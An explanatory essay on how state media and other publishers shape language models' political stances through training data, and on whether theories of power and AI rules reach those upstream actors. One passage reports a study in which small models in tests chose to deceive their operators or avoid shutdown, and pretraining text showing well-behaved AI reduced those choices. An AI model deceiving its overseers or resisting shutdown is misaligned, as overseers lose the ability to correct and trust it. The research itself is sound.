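# Who shapes an AI model's values through its training data, and whether AI governance reaches them

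## How outside text reaches a model, and whom AI rules hold responsible

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model learns to predict from its training corpus, a collection of documents, mostly from the public web, that can run to trillions of words. The organisation that trains the model, its developer, writes little of that text. Newspapers, ministries, companies and private people write the rest for their own reasons, and some of them also decide who may read it and what must not appear at all. Their output and the gaps in it make up the information environment.

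A model can take on the slant of its training text along with the grammar and facts. Someone who neither builds nor uses a model may therefore still affect its answers by changing the text available for training. Whether AI governance can reach this upstream influence is an open question, because AI laws mostly place duties on the organisations that build or use models.

A single political claim can show how outside text reaches a model. Russian state outlets write in English that Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia seized in 2014, "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state outlets write that Russia annexed it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found both versions in FineWeb, a public corpus that anyone can use to train a model. Commercial developers disclose little about their own corpora, so outsiders have to trace the claim through open ones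 like FineWeb.

### From the web page to the corpus

Publishers, and whoever pays or instructs them, are the first to influence what text reaches a model. In the material that Li and colleagues examined, Russian state-controlled outlets published 215,984 English-language articles and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets published 4,066. On most Crimea-related topics, the Russian side supplied 95 to 99 per cent of the factual statements, though these shares exclude the private press, which also writes about Crimea. Money explains part of the volume. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, argue that state-owned outlets have escaped the financial pressure on independent news, which may be why they often have no paywall.

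Other people then copy the claim. To measure this in Chinese text, Waight and colleagues took about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public corpus, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Li and colleagues identify state media by web address, so their totals omit copies on other people's sites, and a developer who blocks a list of addresses will miss them too.

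Next, a crawler has to reach the page. Crawlers are programs that visit web pages and save their text, and many corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of crawled pages. A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away through a small file called robots.txt. As publishers do this, the mix of remaining pages changes. Li and colleagues found that, among state-media pages in English crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. They attribute the last jump, from late 2024, to publishers opting out. Pages from editorially independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. These figures apply outlets' 2025 labels to every year; with 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent. State media of both kinds make up only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of pages in the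 English web text.

The people who prepare a corpus remove junk and duplicates from what the crawler saves, and even routine technical choices at this stage affect the result. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can enter the corpus many times. Li and colleagues counted 118 million state-media articles, a figure that falls to 58 million when repeats are removed.

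Developers can also filter for politics, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering a multilingual model's Russian-language data to address state propaganda. The developers' concern extends beyond state outlets because Russian law suppresses dissent on certain topics, so ordinary Russian web pages on those topics also tend towards the official view.

How far a developer can go with this depends on the language. State media supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion, and controlled outlets wrote more than half of those. A developer who removes them has little else to put in their place. (State funding alone is a poor reason to remove anything. In Māori, state media supply 6.8 per cent of pages, all of them from independent public broadcasters.)

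### From the corpus to the answer

Pretraining comes first and takes in by far the most text. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the model predicts each next word or part of a word a little better. The claim about Crimea shifts the weights slightly, as does every rival account of the same events, so there is no separate entry that an engineer could look up and delete. The name of the source can also be lost. The developer decides how much of each kind of text goes in, but Waight and colleagues cite work suggesting that developers cannot easily remove a particular influence later without damaging the model.

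The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. In post-training, the developer first trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The rankers follow rules that the developer writes. OpenAI publishes a version of its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. A developer can use these rules to decide whether the model should answer a question about Crimea with the position in international law, give both governments' accounts, or refuse to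 answer.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows how much fine-tuning on examples can change a model's answers. The researchers fine-tuned the same small Llama model separately on two popular sets of examples and tracked its answers about immigration. One set, drawn from real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. The other set barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Ranking-based training on standard data then changed little. The study deliberately excluded pretraining, so it cannot show that fine-tuning erases what a model learned earlier.

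After training, an organisation called the deployer puts the model to use under its own authority. This may be the developer itself or another organisation, such as a bank that builds a help desk on a model it has licensed. The deployer can add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question), block certain requests, or alter an answer before it reaches the user.

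The claim about Crimea can also reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval, since many chatbots look up web pages when a user asks a question. Discussions of propaganda in chatbots often fail to separate retrieval from training. Retrieved text affects the answer but, unlike training text, doesn't change the model. If a retrieved page disappears from the web, it stops affecting later answers, whereas a model that trained on the page keeps whatever it learned until the developer retrains or replaces it.

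Different people control the two routes, or the same people control each one separately. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect text for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search. A site can allow one and block the other, so a newspaper can keep its archive out of future models and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply when ChatGPT visits a page at a user's request.

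Retrieved text can change a model's answers without any retraining. Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries claiming them, and supplied articles from those countries' state media. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of sixteen set-ups, rose in two and stayed about level in the rest. Answers differed most between languages when the model received only English-language articles from the country whose language the question used. All four models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ now. If a chatbot repeats the Russian position on Crimea with its search tool switched on, that is very weak evidence about its weights.

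### What a slanted answer is evidence of

Model values, in the sense that matters here, are a model's stable tendencies to favour some positions, actors or actions over others. A stance is the position it takes in answer to a particular question. Nobody can observe the first directly, so researchers collect stances and infer values from them. Bhatia and colleagues make the inference explicit. For a topic $T$ they put many questions $x$ to the model, collect several answers $y$ to each, and have a second model estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on the topic is then the average:

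$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,], \quad s \in \{\text{support}, \text{neutral}, \text{oppose}\}$$

Averaging across wordings reduces the effect of any single wording. It does not help if the method of asking is itself misleading, and there is some reason to worry that it is.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss election questionnaire and found the usual result, that they agreed most with left-wing parties. He then gave nine leading models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referenda and asked them to vote. One refused to vote on nearly all of them. The other eight agreed most, on the whole, with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link between the two, and part of the shift towards the centre may come from replacing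 a four-point scale with a yes-or-no vote.

The user can also affect the stance a model expresses. Timoneda varied the user's apparent politics across 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems and found that OpenAI's system mirrored the user on abortion, so it has no single stance on the issue.

Much less research has examined how models act than how they answer questions. Early work, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026), relied heavily on survey-style questions. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared ten models' questionnaire answers with the actions they picked in 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found a correlation of only about 0.3. The correlation for human volunteers was also weak, at 0.4, so the models' result hardly proves that they have no values. Picking an action from a list is also still a way of answering a question. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues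 (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made twenty models carry out the tasks they chose. They found consistent preferences, for instance against tedious work, but they studied preferences about tasks, not politics.

Only one of these experiments on action varies the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on corpora that portrayed AI systems differently, then had each model choose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its operators or avoiding shutdown. When about one per cent of the text showed AI systems behaving well, harmful choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened the effect of the corpus but did not remove it. So text can shape the actions a model chooses as well as its opinions, at least in small models and on multiple-choice tests. Nearly all the evidence on state media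 and other political text, including Waight and colleagues' findings on how favourably models describe governments, concerns the opinions models express. A slanted answer shows that something between the source text and the answer produced a slant, but it is weak evidence that the model holds a lasting value.

### Whom the rules reach

AI rules still have to hold somebody responsible, usually the developer (which EU law calls the provider) and the deployer. This is practical because a regulator can identify these organisations, order them to change a product they control, and collect fines from them. It has none of these advantages with a foreign news agency, and the owner of a website that copied the agency's article may not even know that the text ended up in a corpus. A domestic publisher is easier to find, but a law dictating what newspapers print in order to influence future chatbots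 would conflict with press freedom.

The objection is that this arrangement misses political influence that reaches a model through its training text. Public debate about political influence on chatbots tends to focus on changes that companies make themselves, such as one by xAI that steered its Grok chatbot towards one political topic. Waight and colleagues argue that institutions can also affect AI systems they do not regulate, perhaps unintentionally, through the text those systems learn from. In the strongest version of the argument, a government fills the web with its own account and silences the alternatives. Copies spread to sites with no visible link to the government, while independent publishers withdraw their text from web crawls for commercial reasons. A developer then trains a model on what is left, in good faith and in compliance with every rule that applies to it. The model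 leans towards the government's account, but the law can pursue only the developer, which neither wrote the slanted text nor knew about the slant. Fining the developer does not stop the government, and in a language like Uyghur the developer may have no better text to buy.

Even broad accounts of who has a stake in a model can leave out a ministry that writes training text for a model it will never use or regulate. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions or values, as a question of governance. It names developers, users, regulators and affected people as the parties whose values may conflict, but the ministry does not fit easily into any of these groups.

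Defenders of the present arrangement reply that outside text can affect people only through the developer's choices. The developer selects the crawl, sets the filters and the proportions, writes the fine-tuning examples and decides what the chatbot may look up. A food company is liable for a contaminated ingredient no matter who grew it, and that liability makes the company test its suppliers. On this view, the law should punish developers for not knowing what is in the corpus, and TildeOpen's filters show that a developer can look.

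Timoneda's results are some of the best evidence for this side. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user, while OpenAI's system agreed with every user. If web text determined such behaviour, the companies' systems should have behaved much alike, because they were trained on much the same text. All six systems did side with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which suggests that their restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability to take sides.

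Five American and five Chinese models made almost identical choices in the dilemmas that Huang and colleagues used, with correlations of 0.99 or higher. Huang and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, which would mean that developers shaped the choices. But training on the same web text would also be expected to make the models agree. Timoneda points out that developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell which stage of training produced a given answer, so outsiders can't determine which explanation is right.

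## What would count as governing a model's values: theories of power

A ministry that fills the web with its own account and a developer that trains a model on the result both affect the model. Saying that either governs the model's values is a stronger claim, and whether it is true depends on what "power" means. Political scientists debated that question for decades, at first because they could not agree on who ran American cities. They repeatedly found cases that resemble a slanted training corpus, in which someone regularly gets a favourable outcome but nobody can point to when they won it.

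This section applies all the theories to one invented example. A government has built a large dam and plans a second. A training corpus contains 100 documents about the first dam. The water ministry wrote 90 of them, mostly about electricity and irrigation, and journalists, engineers and a villagers' association wrote the other 10. A developer trains a chatbot on the corpus, and people who live where the second dam would stand ask it whether the first dam was a success.

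### Getting someone to act differently

Most of the later argument starts from Dahl's definition of power in *The Concept of Power* (1957). One actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what the other "would not otherwise do". A police officer who diverts traffic from its usual route has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who orders them to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway.

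Dahl made this measurable by comparing two probabilities. If $w$ is something that actor $A$ does, $\bar{w}$ is $A$ not doing it, and $x$ is a response by the other party $a$, the amount of power is

$$M = P(a, x \mid A, w) - P(a, x \mid A, \bar{w})$$

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so $M$ is 0.98.

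Measuring $M$ would require training the model twice, with the ministry's documents and without them, and comparing the answers. The ministry's 90 per cent share of the documents doesn't measure it. Suppose the chatbot calls the dam a success in 70 per cent of its answers with the documents and 40 per cent without. Then $M$ is 0.3. But the model might praise the dam just as often without them, perhaps because it was trained on thousands of positive documents about other dams. In that case $M$ is zero and the ministry resembles the man on the street corner. $M$ can also be negative, as with Dahl's imaginary son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. A ministry that publishes so much that the developer notices and deletes all its pages could end up with a less favourable model than if it had published nothing.

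Dahl restricted power to relations among people, so the 0.3 is only half of what he would want to know. The other half is what the answers do to the residents. If a favourable answer, in place of an unfavourable one, makes a resident 10 percentage points more likely to support the second dam, the ministry's text adds about $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$, or three supporters per hundred users. (This assumes that the text affects residents only by changing which answer they get.)

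The definition is very useful because applying it requires a comparison. Its weakness lay in what Dahl and his followers went on to study. In *Who Governs?* (1961), his book on the city of New Haven, Dahl counted whose proposals succeeded and whose failed in a series of contested decisions, as Lukes recounts in *Power* (1974, second edition 2005). A researcher who did the same at the developer's offices would read the minutes of meetings about training data and count no successes for the ministry, which attended none of those meetings.

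### Keeping matters off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that counting who wins disputes overlooks the disputes that never begin. An actor also has power when it sustains values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public discussion, which is agenda-setting power in the political sense. When this works best, no identifiable decision takes place. In later work, which Lukes quotes, they called this "nondecision-making", in which demands for change are stifled before anyone voices them or before they reach the place where someone could act on them.

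Suppose that several hundred villagers died after the government resettled them, and that the ministry kept journalists out of the resettlement sites. None of the 100 documents mentions the deaths. The chatbot weighs electricity and irrigation against cost overruns and seems balanced. Counting documents by author would not reveal the gap, because it would exist even if the ministry had written only ten and the shut-out journalists had written 90. Giving the ten independent documents as much weight in training as the ministry's 90 would not fill the gap either, because they don't mention the deaths.

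Bachrach and Baratz required evidence of a grievance. A petition from the villagers that no newspaper would print would count. If a researcher finds no conflict, open or hidden, Bachrach and Baratz presume that people agree with the way things are. So if the villagers had come to see the deaths as a normal consequence of progress, a researcher using this method would find no exercise of power.

Researchers on the news media use the word agenda for something else. McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the issues that these voters thought most important with the issues that the news covered most, and the two rankings matched almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.96. The finding is about attention, and nobody has to suppress anything for it to hold. (It is also a correlation, which leaves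 open whether editors were following their readers.)

The equivalent test for the dam would be whether residents who use the chatbot come to rank irrigation above resettlement because the ministry wrote so much about irrigation. That could happen even if the corpus contained full reports of the deaths. Conversely, villagers may think about the deaths every day and still find no official body that will hear them. Researchers studying a model therefore have to distinguish a subject that the text omits from one that it mentions less often.

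### Shaping what people want

Lukes argues that both earlier views depend too much on conflict. He regards shaping what others believe and want as the supreme exercise of power, and an actor who can do this need never face opposition. Such power is hard to prove, because if nobody complains, a researcher must give some reason to think that people would otherwise have wanted something else and identify the mechanism that stopped them.

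Lukes's best case comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed controls in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, waited until 1962. The company hardly intervened. Its executives agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing about it. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. People presumably do not want to be poisoned, and East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary's residents might have done if the company had been weaker. A comparable study of the dam would need a similar region where people had read more varied accounts.

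Lukes says that power of this kind works against people's "real interests", meaning what they would choose if they were relatively free of that power. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, had already objected that the idea lets an analyst accuse anyone who disagrees of false consciousness. Lukes replies that the people concerned must identify their own interests, and that researchers can watch what they do when control weakens or a way out appears. For instance, members of India's lowest castes converted in large numbers to religions that preached equality, which is evidence that they had not accepted their rank.

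In the second edition, Lukes also stopped defining power as harm to someone's interests, since powerful people can benefit others. The main author of a corpus can therefore have power even when a model's users benefit. For example, if a health ministry wrote 90 of 100 documents about vaccination schedules, and wrote them accurately, a model that repeats them serves its users well.

Whoever shapes a language model's training text shapes its tendencies from the start, but Lukes's test for this kind of power can't be applied to the model. The test depends on what someone would want without the influence. A villager had a life and concerns before reading the ministry's documents, whereas a model without training text has no views, and training it on other text produces a different model with other people's influences in it. Researchers could train a second model on a mixed set of documents and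 learn how the ministry changed the answers, but the comparison wouldn't tell them which answers were in the model's interest.

LaCroix reaches the same conclusion more directly, arguing that an AI agent has no inherent values, only the objectives that people program into it. People do program the training objective, which is to predict text, but nobody programmed a view of the dam. Models do pick up stable tendencies that no one specified, such as the dislike of tedious tasks that Wang and colleagues measured, but a stable tendency is not an interest. Someone who believes that models have a welfare of their own might disagree, but they would have to explain how a flattering account of a dam makes a model worse off.

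Lukes's theory therefore applies to the people who rely on the model. The residents near the second dam have an interest in knowing about the deaths, and the model is part of what keeps that information from them. The developer may also be a victim, if it wanted to sell an even-handed product and unknowingly sold the ministry's account.

### Structural power, and where writers on AI have looked for it

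Susan Strange's *States and Markets* (1988), a book about the world economy, helps explain why the ministry wrote 90 of the documents and the villagers so few. Strange contrasted power of Dahl's kind with structural power, the power to shape the conditions within which others have to make their choices. She found it in four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. The knowledge structure covers what people believe and know, the channels through which ideas travel, and who may use those channels. Power over it often means denying knowledge to others, which is harder to see than spreading it.

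The ministry holds the dam's engineering records and decides which to release. It publishes for free, while a newspaper that depends on subscriptions may close its archive to crawlers. The developer collected little text in the villagers' language. All of this affects the count of documents, and much of it has nothing to do with anyone's opinion of the dam. Strange's approach can explain the figure of 90, which Dahl's takes as given. But showing who controls the records and channels does not show that the model learned anything from them, so someone still has to run Dahl's comparison.

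Recent writers have applied Strange's idea to AI, mostly to its finance and infrastructure. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that structural power over AI includes control of finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms, as well as ownership of models or data. His framework runs from finance through infrastructure and capability to productivity, and it explains well how a country can use AI everywhere while controlling none of its foundations. He lists data as a material input, alongside semiconductors and energy, so 100 documents about a dam would count as a resource regardless of how they describe the dam.

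Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, come closer to the question of values. They discuss the power to define what counts as "open" AI, the power to decide what developers release and who has the computing capacity to use it, and a "value-encoding power" to build particular values into a model. They use "agenda-setting" mostly for large firms' influence over which problems AI policy and research take up. They attribute value-encoding power to a model's creators and other contributors, who exercise it through training data, alignment and limits on use.

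Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model avoids discussing Tiananmen Square and repeats government talking points. They treat such behaviour as a reflection of developers' agendas. The refusal to discuss Tiananmen does look like a deliberate product decision, but the talking points could have come from Chinese state media in the training text without anyone at the company choosing them. Attributing every value that enters through the data to a model's creators assumes that they put it there.

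These writers have a practical reason to concentrate on firms and capital. Investments, data centres and release decisions leave records, but the influence of a ministry's press releases on a model is much harder to document.

### Whether power requires intention

Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects. By that definition, the water ministry has no power over the model's users if it wrote only for citizens and journalists and never thought about chatbots. A good argument for Russell's view is that everybody affects everybody else. Volunteers who write encyclopedia articles about dams also change what models learn, and it seems odd to call them rulers of public opinion. A penalty also cannot deter an effect that nobody is trying to produce.

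But most of the theories above reject the requirement. Dahl notes that his measure does not depend on what $A$ intends. Bachrach and Baratz describe elites who dominate without being conscious of it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. Lukes gives the fullest argument. He argues that a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its managers believe the medicine is safe, because they could have found out that it wasn't. Cigarette companies had no such power over smokers' health before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. For Lukes, we call people powerful in order to hold them responsible, and nobody is responsible for consequences they could not have discovered.

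By this standard, a ministry that posted its documents in 2010 did not exercise power over today's chatbot users. A ministry that posts the same documents now may well do so, because researchers have since published findings on how state media affect models. Every publisher now knows that companies train models on the web, but Lukes's condition requires more specific knowledge. A ministry can search an open corpus, discover that it wrote nine-tenths of the text on a subject, and ask what effect that has on models. Most bloggers who ran the same search would find no effect for which they could be held responsible.

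Lukes is right that power does not need intention. Intention is still worth establishing, because it predicts how the ministry will respond when a developer filters out its website. The ministry will probably carry on as before if it wrote for citizens, but it will move its text to new sites if it was writing for models.

### Powerful, or only lucky

Suppose independent writers had produced 60 documents about the dam, and 50 of them disappeared from the corpus when newspapers closed their archives to crawlers for commercial reasons. The ministry's share would rise from 60 per cent (90 of 150) to 90 per cent (90 of 100) without the ministry doing anything. Li and colleagues found a shift of this sort in English web crawls.

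The political theorist Keith Dowding would call the ministry "systematically lucky". He builds on Brian Barry, who defines luck as the chance of getting what one wants without trying, and power as the ability to get it against opposition. Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck* that, on Barry's account, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful if its interests coincide more often with those of the United States. Dowding adds that such luck need not be random. Capitalists in a capitalist democracy predictably get much of what they want, because governments that depend on economic growth avoid upsetting them. He distinguishes power from luck by whether the beneficiaries can respond when someone challenges them, which only powerful actors can do.

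Dowding also warns against assuming that whenever a group is powerless, someone made it so. The villagers may have written little because few of them publish online. On his reading of Gary, no resident had much reason to lead the campaign for clean air, because each would benefit only a little. US Steel was lucky in its opponents, and East Chicago acted sooner partly because one official was unusually energetic.

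Lukes and Haglund reply that an advantage which recurs year after year needs a better explanation than luck. Scandinavian countries distribute income quite differently from other capitalist countries, so the luck of capitalists depends on political choices, and calling it luck treats those choices as if they were not political. The other side's weakness may also have a cause. American workers, for example, find it hard to organise partly because employers face only mild penalties for breaking labour law. In a 2021 reply to Dowding, Lukes adds that power relations can persist through inaction and across generations, without anyone considering them.

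The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lukes and Haglund ask where an advantage came from, which in the case of the dam depends on the evidence. If the ministry had closed the newspapers, or withheld advertising until they needed paywalls, it would be absurd to call its 90 per cent share luck. If the newspapers acted for their own reasons, Dowding's description is accurate and points to the right remedy. Paying the newspapers for access might bring the 50 documents back, whereas no order to the ministry would. His test also distinguishes between two ministries with identical shares of the corpus. When the developer decides to exclude official websites, one ministry's text disappears from the next model, while the other ministry gets its text republished elsewhere or threatens to ban the chatbot from the country.

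Dowding's distinction therefore helps to decide when influence amounts to governing, and it can count against treating the ministry as a ruler of the model. Lukes's theory can too, though this is less expected. He discusses a city where many people cannot find decent housing because thousands of buyers, lenders and planners each pursue their own interests. Nobody designed the shortage, but Lukes considers politicians powerful if they could relieve it and do not. In the invented case, the developer is best placed to correct the imbalance, because it could buy the newspapers' archives or have the chatbot warn users that its information comes mostly from the government. Critics of developer-centred rules might cite Lukes's theory against them, but it also supports holding developers responsible for imbalances they could correct and do not.

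### Five questions for the cases

These disputes leave five things to find out about any government, company or platform that may have shaped a model through its training text.

1. Can the actor change what the corpus contains or lacks? Publishing, paying others to publish, censoring and closing an archive all count. Power is a capacity, so an actor that could withdraw its text tomorrow has some even if it never does. Gaps need separate attention, because a count of documents cannot reveal them.

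2. Does the change alter the model? The best evidence is Dahl's comparison between a model trained with the text and one trained without it. A complication that Lukes raises is that two causes may each be sufficient. If the ministry and a state news agency each published enough to make the model praise the dam, removing either alone would change nothing, and $M$ would be zero for both. Experimenters therefore need to remove related sources together as well as one at a time.

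3. Is the change intended? Influence without intention is still influence, but an actor who aims at models will adapt to countermeasures. Evidence of intention might be a contract, an instruction, or a website with no human readers.

4. Can someone else block it? It is reasonable to say that an actor with upstream influence governs the model's values only if the effect survives when others try to stop it. The developer is usually the one in a position to try, so this is where the view that developers remain in charge is right or wrong.

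5. Does anyone answer for it? Somebody may owe an explanation to a regulator, a court, voters or customers. The ministry may answer to its own parliament for what it tells citizens and to nobody for what it teaches a foreign chatbot. The developer may answer for the chatbot's output without having to know who wrote the text behind it.

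## Chinese state media in the training data of Western models

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party is the closest real counterpart to the invented water ministry. It supplies newspapers with finished text on political subjects and directs them to print it. The department has no authority over American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but in a May 2026 paper in *Nature*, Waight and colleagues argue that Chinese state media make these companies' models describe the Chinese government more favorably, especially when people ask in Chinese. The paper combines six studies. Waight and colleagues concede that none is decisive alone, so the argument depends on how well the results fit together.

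### Finding the text in a corpus

Waight and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. They avoid the word "propaganda", which people often use just to discredit media they oppose. Of the roughly 730,000 articles they collected, 530,694 appeared in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022, and earlier research had linked those articles to government scripts. The rest come from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Publicity Department.

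The researchers searched the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX by comparing the runs of five words in each document with those in the articles. They scored each pair of texts from 0, for no shared runs, to 1, for the same runs in the same proportions, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. They chose this threshold after two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant thought that 86 per cent involved copying and the other 95 per cent. Most matched pages contain a passage of official text among other material, and few are complete reprints.

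The search found 3.1 million matches, 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents. Pages that mention football or the weather matched at about that rate, while pages that mention political leaders and institutions matched at rates from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent. State-coordinated text is therefore most common on the subjects the government cares most about.

CulturaX contains 41 documents that match Chinese state text for every page from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text by the same method, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1. That is still large, since the collections of state text and Wikipedia text they searched with were of similar size.

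### Why blocking official websites would miss most of it

Because only about 12 per cent of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of the material in place:

$$3.1 \text{ million} \times (1 - 0.12) \approx 2.7 \text{ million}$$

The number of matched documents left after the block may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers' list of sites was probably incomplete and they had to leave out two parts of CulturaX with missing or faulty web addresses. Even if the block removed twice the estimated share, about 2.4 million matched documents would remain.

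Blocking the same sites would also be wasteful, because they supply 7.64 per cent of all Chinese documents in the corpus, or about 14.5 million. A developer would discard roughly 38 documents for every matched one removed, and many of the others would be ordinary news and public information.

Li and colleagues counted pages by web address and found that state media supply only 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion. Twelve per cent of 1.64 per cent is also 0.2 per cent, but the close agreement is partly luck, because the corpora and the lists of sites differ.

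The ten sites with the most matched documents include Xinhua, the state news agency, and the website of China's cabinet, but also a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Waight and colleagues think that newspapers ordered to print scripts account for some of the matches, but that standard official phrasing repeated across the Chinese internet probably accounts for more. The 3.1 million therefore includes pages whose owners adopted the government's wording without being told to.

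A developer could search for the wording of state articles, as the researchers did. This would catch copies on any site but miss thorough paraphrases, and it requires an archive of those articles to compare against.

The copying also hides where a claim came from. Someone who reads Xinhua can see whose account it is, but a copy on a manufacturer's website no longer shows the source, and a chatbot that has learned from the copy presents the claim in its own words. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, as does the title of Hendrix (2026), *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. The term fits the way a source disappears, but none of the six studies tested whether people believe a government's claims more readily when a chatbot repeats them. The researchers infer that danger from other work on how persuasive chatbots can be.

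### What commercial models can recite

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their corpora secret. The researchers tested whether those corpora also contain state-coordinated text by checking what the models had memorised, since models memorise some of the text that appears often in their training data. They chose about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced nearly the same ending. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

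Official Chinese is formulaic, so perhaps a model could guess the endings without having seen them. The researchers checked this by measuring how predictable each opening was, using Shannon entropy:

$$H(X) = -\sum_{i} p(x_i) \log p(x_i)$$

Here $X$ is the opening ten words, the $x_i$ are the different continuations found in CulturaX, and $p(x_i)$ is how often each one occurs. If every document continues the phrase identically, $H$ is zero. The median $H$ was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary ones, several of which were website disclaimers that hardly vary. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes memorisation the better explanation.

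The models also reproduced 37 different three-sentence passages from scripted articles. One was Xi Jinping's condolence message to Lebanon's president after the 2020 Beirut explosion. The researchers tried thousands of passages, so reproduction was rare, but it is good evidence that whole state articles were in the training data.

The paper's main tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies with models that were current when the paper appeared and reported the results on their project website. The newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates, and they still complete state phrases at least as often as phrases from general web text.

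### Adding the text to a small model

A model can recite a slogan without agreeing with it. To find out whether state-coordinated text changes a model's stance, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

- One learned from scripted news.
- One learned from news that the government controlled but had not scripted. The researchers matched these articles to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
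- One learned from ordinary Chinese web pages in CulturaX, after the researchers had removed pages that resembled state-coordinated text.

All three versions, and the original model, then received the same fine-tuning on mostly English instructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original's answers and picked the answer more favourable to China. A version that had not changed would win about half the time. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model won almost 80 per cent of the comparisons.

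All three kinds of text made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After 64,000 training examples, the researchers asked each version in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted news answered that it is not, and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

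This is close to the comparison that Dahl's definition of power requires, since the researchers controlled which text the model received. The unscripted news shows that the result doesn't come merely from using Chinese news about the same subjects. It also makes the test conservative, because the state also controls those newspapers, so the difference between the two versions leaves out part of the state's influence. However, the win rate records how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

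The effect was largest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over strongly to the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, then to Japanese and, less strongly, Korean. Each of these writing systems shares fewer text units with the mainland's simplified characters than the one before it. Answers in English also shifted, but less.

### Asking commercial models in two languages

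Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4o without Chinese state media, so Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese and English instead. A model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. If state media affect it, its answers to the same questions should therefore be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

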